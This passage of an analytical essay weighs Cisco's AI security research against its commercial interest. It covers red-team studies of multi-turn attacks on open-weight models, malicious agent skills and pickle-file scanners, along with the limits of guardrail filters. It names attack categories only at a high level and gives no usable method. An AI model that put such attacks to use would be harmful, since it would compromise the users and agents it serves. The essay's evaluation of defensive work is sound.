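Filters still catch careless attacks, and a warning can lead someone to read a skill before installing it. The evidence that a filter can make an agent with broad access safe is much weaker.

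### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco makes money selling defenses against the problems it describes. Channel Post MEA's *Cisco Advances Agentic-Era Security with Expanded AI Defense and AI-Aware SASE* lists AI Defense features that closely match the report's warnings, including an inventory of AI components, a catalog of MCP servers, multi-turn attack tests and guardrails for agents. In March 2026, Cisco (2026) announced identity and access controls for agents in other products. It also used the gap between 83% and 29% to advertise its April webinar.

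The conflict is clearest in the study of open-weight models. Chang and colleagues ran it with an AI Defense product and wrote that the findings highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". Their results are evidence that the models need more protection, but the researchers did not test whether a product like AI Defense would have stopped the attacks. To do that, they would have had to repeat the attacks with a guardrail switched on and compare the success rates.

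Cisco published a good deal that lets others judge its work. It named the models, attack strategies and scoring method in its study, and warned that the automated judge makes mistakes. But outsiders can't repeat the single-turn tests exactly, because the prompts come from a private database. The scanners are free and their basic checks don't need a Cisco account, though they can also attract customers through an optional link to AI Defense. When it released the fuzzer, Cisco also disclosed flaws in its own commercial scanner, which a company interested only in sales might have withheld.

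Independent sources agree with Cisco about several problems. Trail of Bits found that pickle scanners miss malicious files, and Bin Adil and Aamir found that most models lack a documented parent. There is much less agreement that Cisco's tools solve them. Most of the unfavorable tests come from researchers who were presenting a competing detector, so they, like Cisco, have an interest in the results. This objection is weaker for *MaliciousSkillBench*, because none of the detectors it compared, including one trained for the benchmark, combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

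The best-supported advice is to restrict an agent's access, which often requires only changing some settings. Cisco also sells access controls, so it can profit from this advice too. But a company can remove its invoice agent's permission to email strangers without buying anything, and should do so before paying for a filter.
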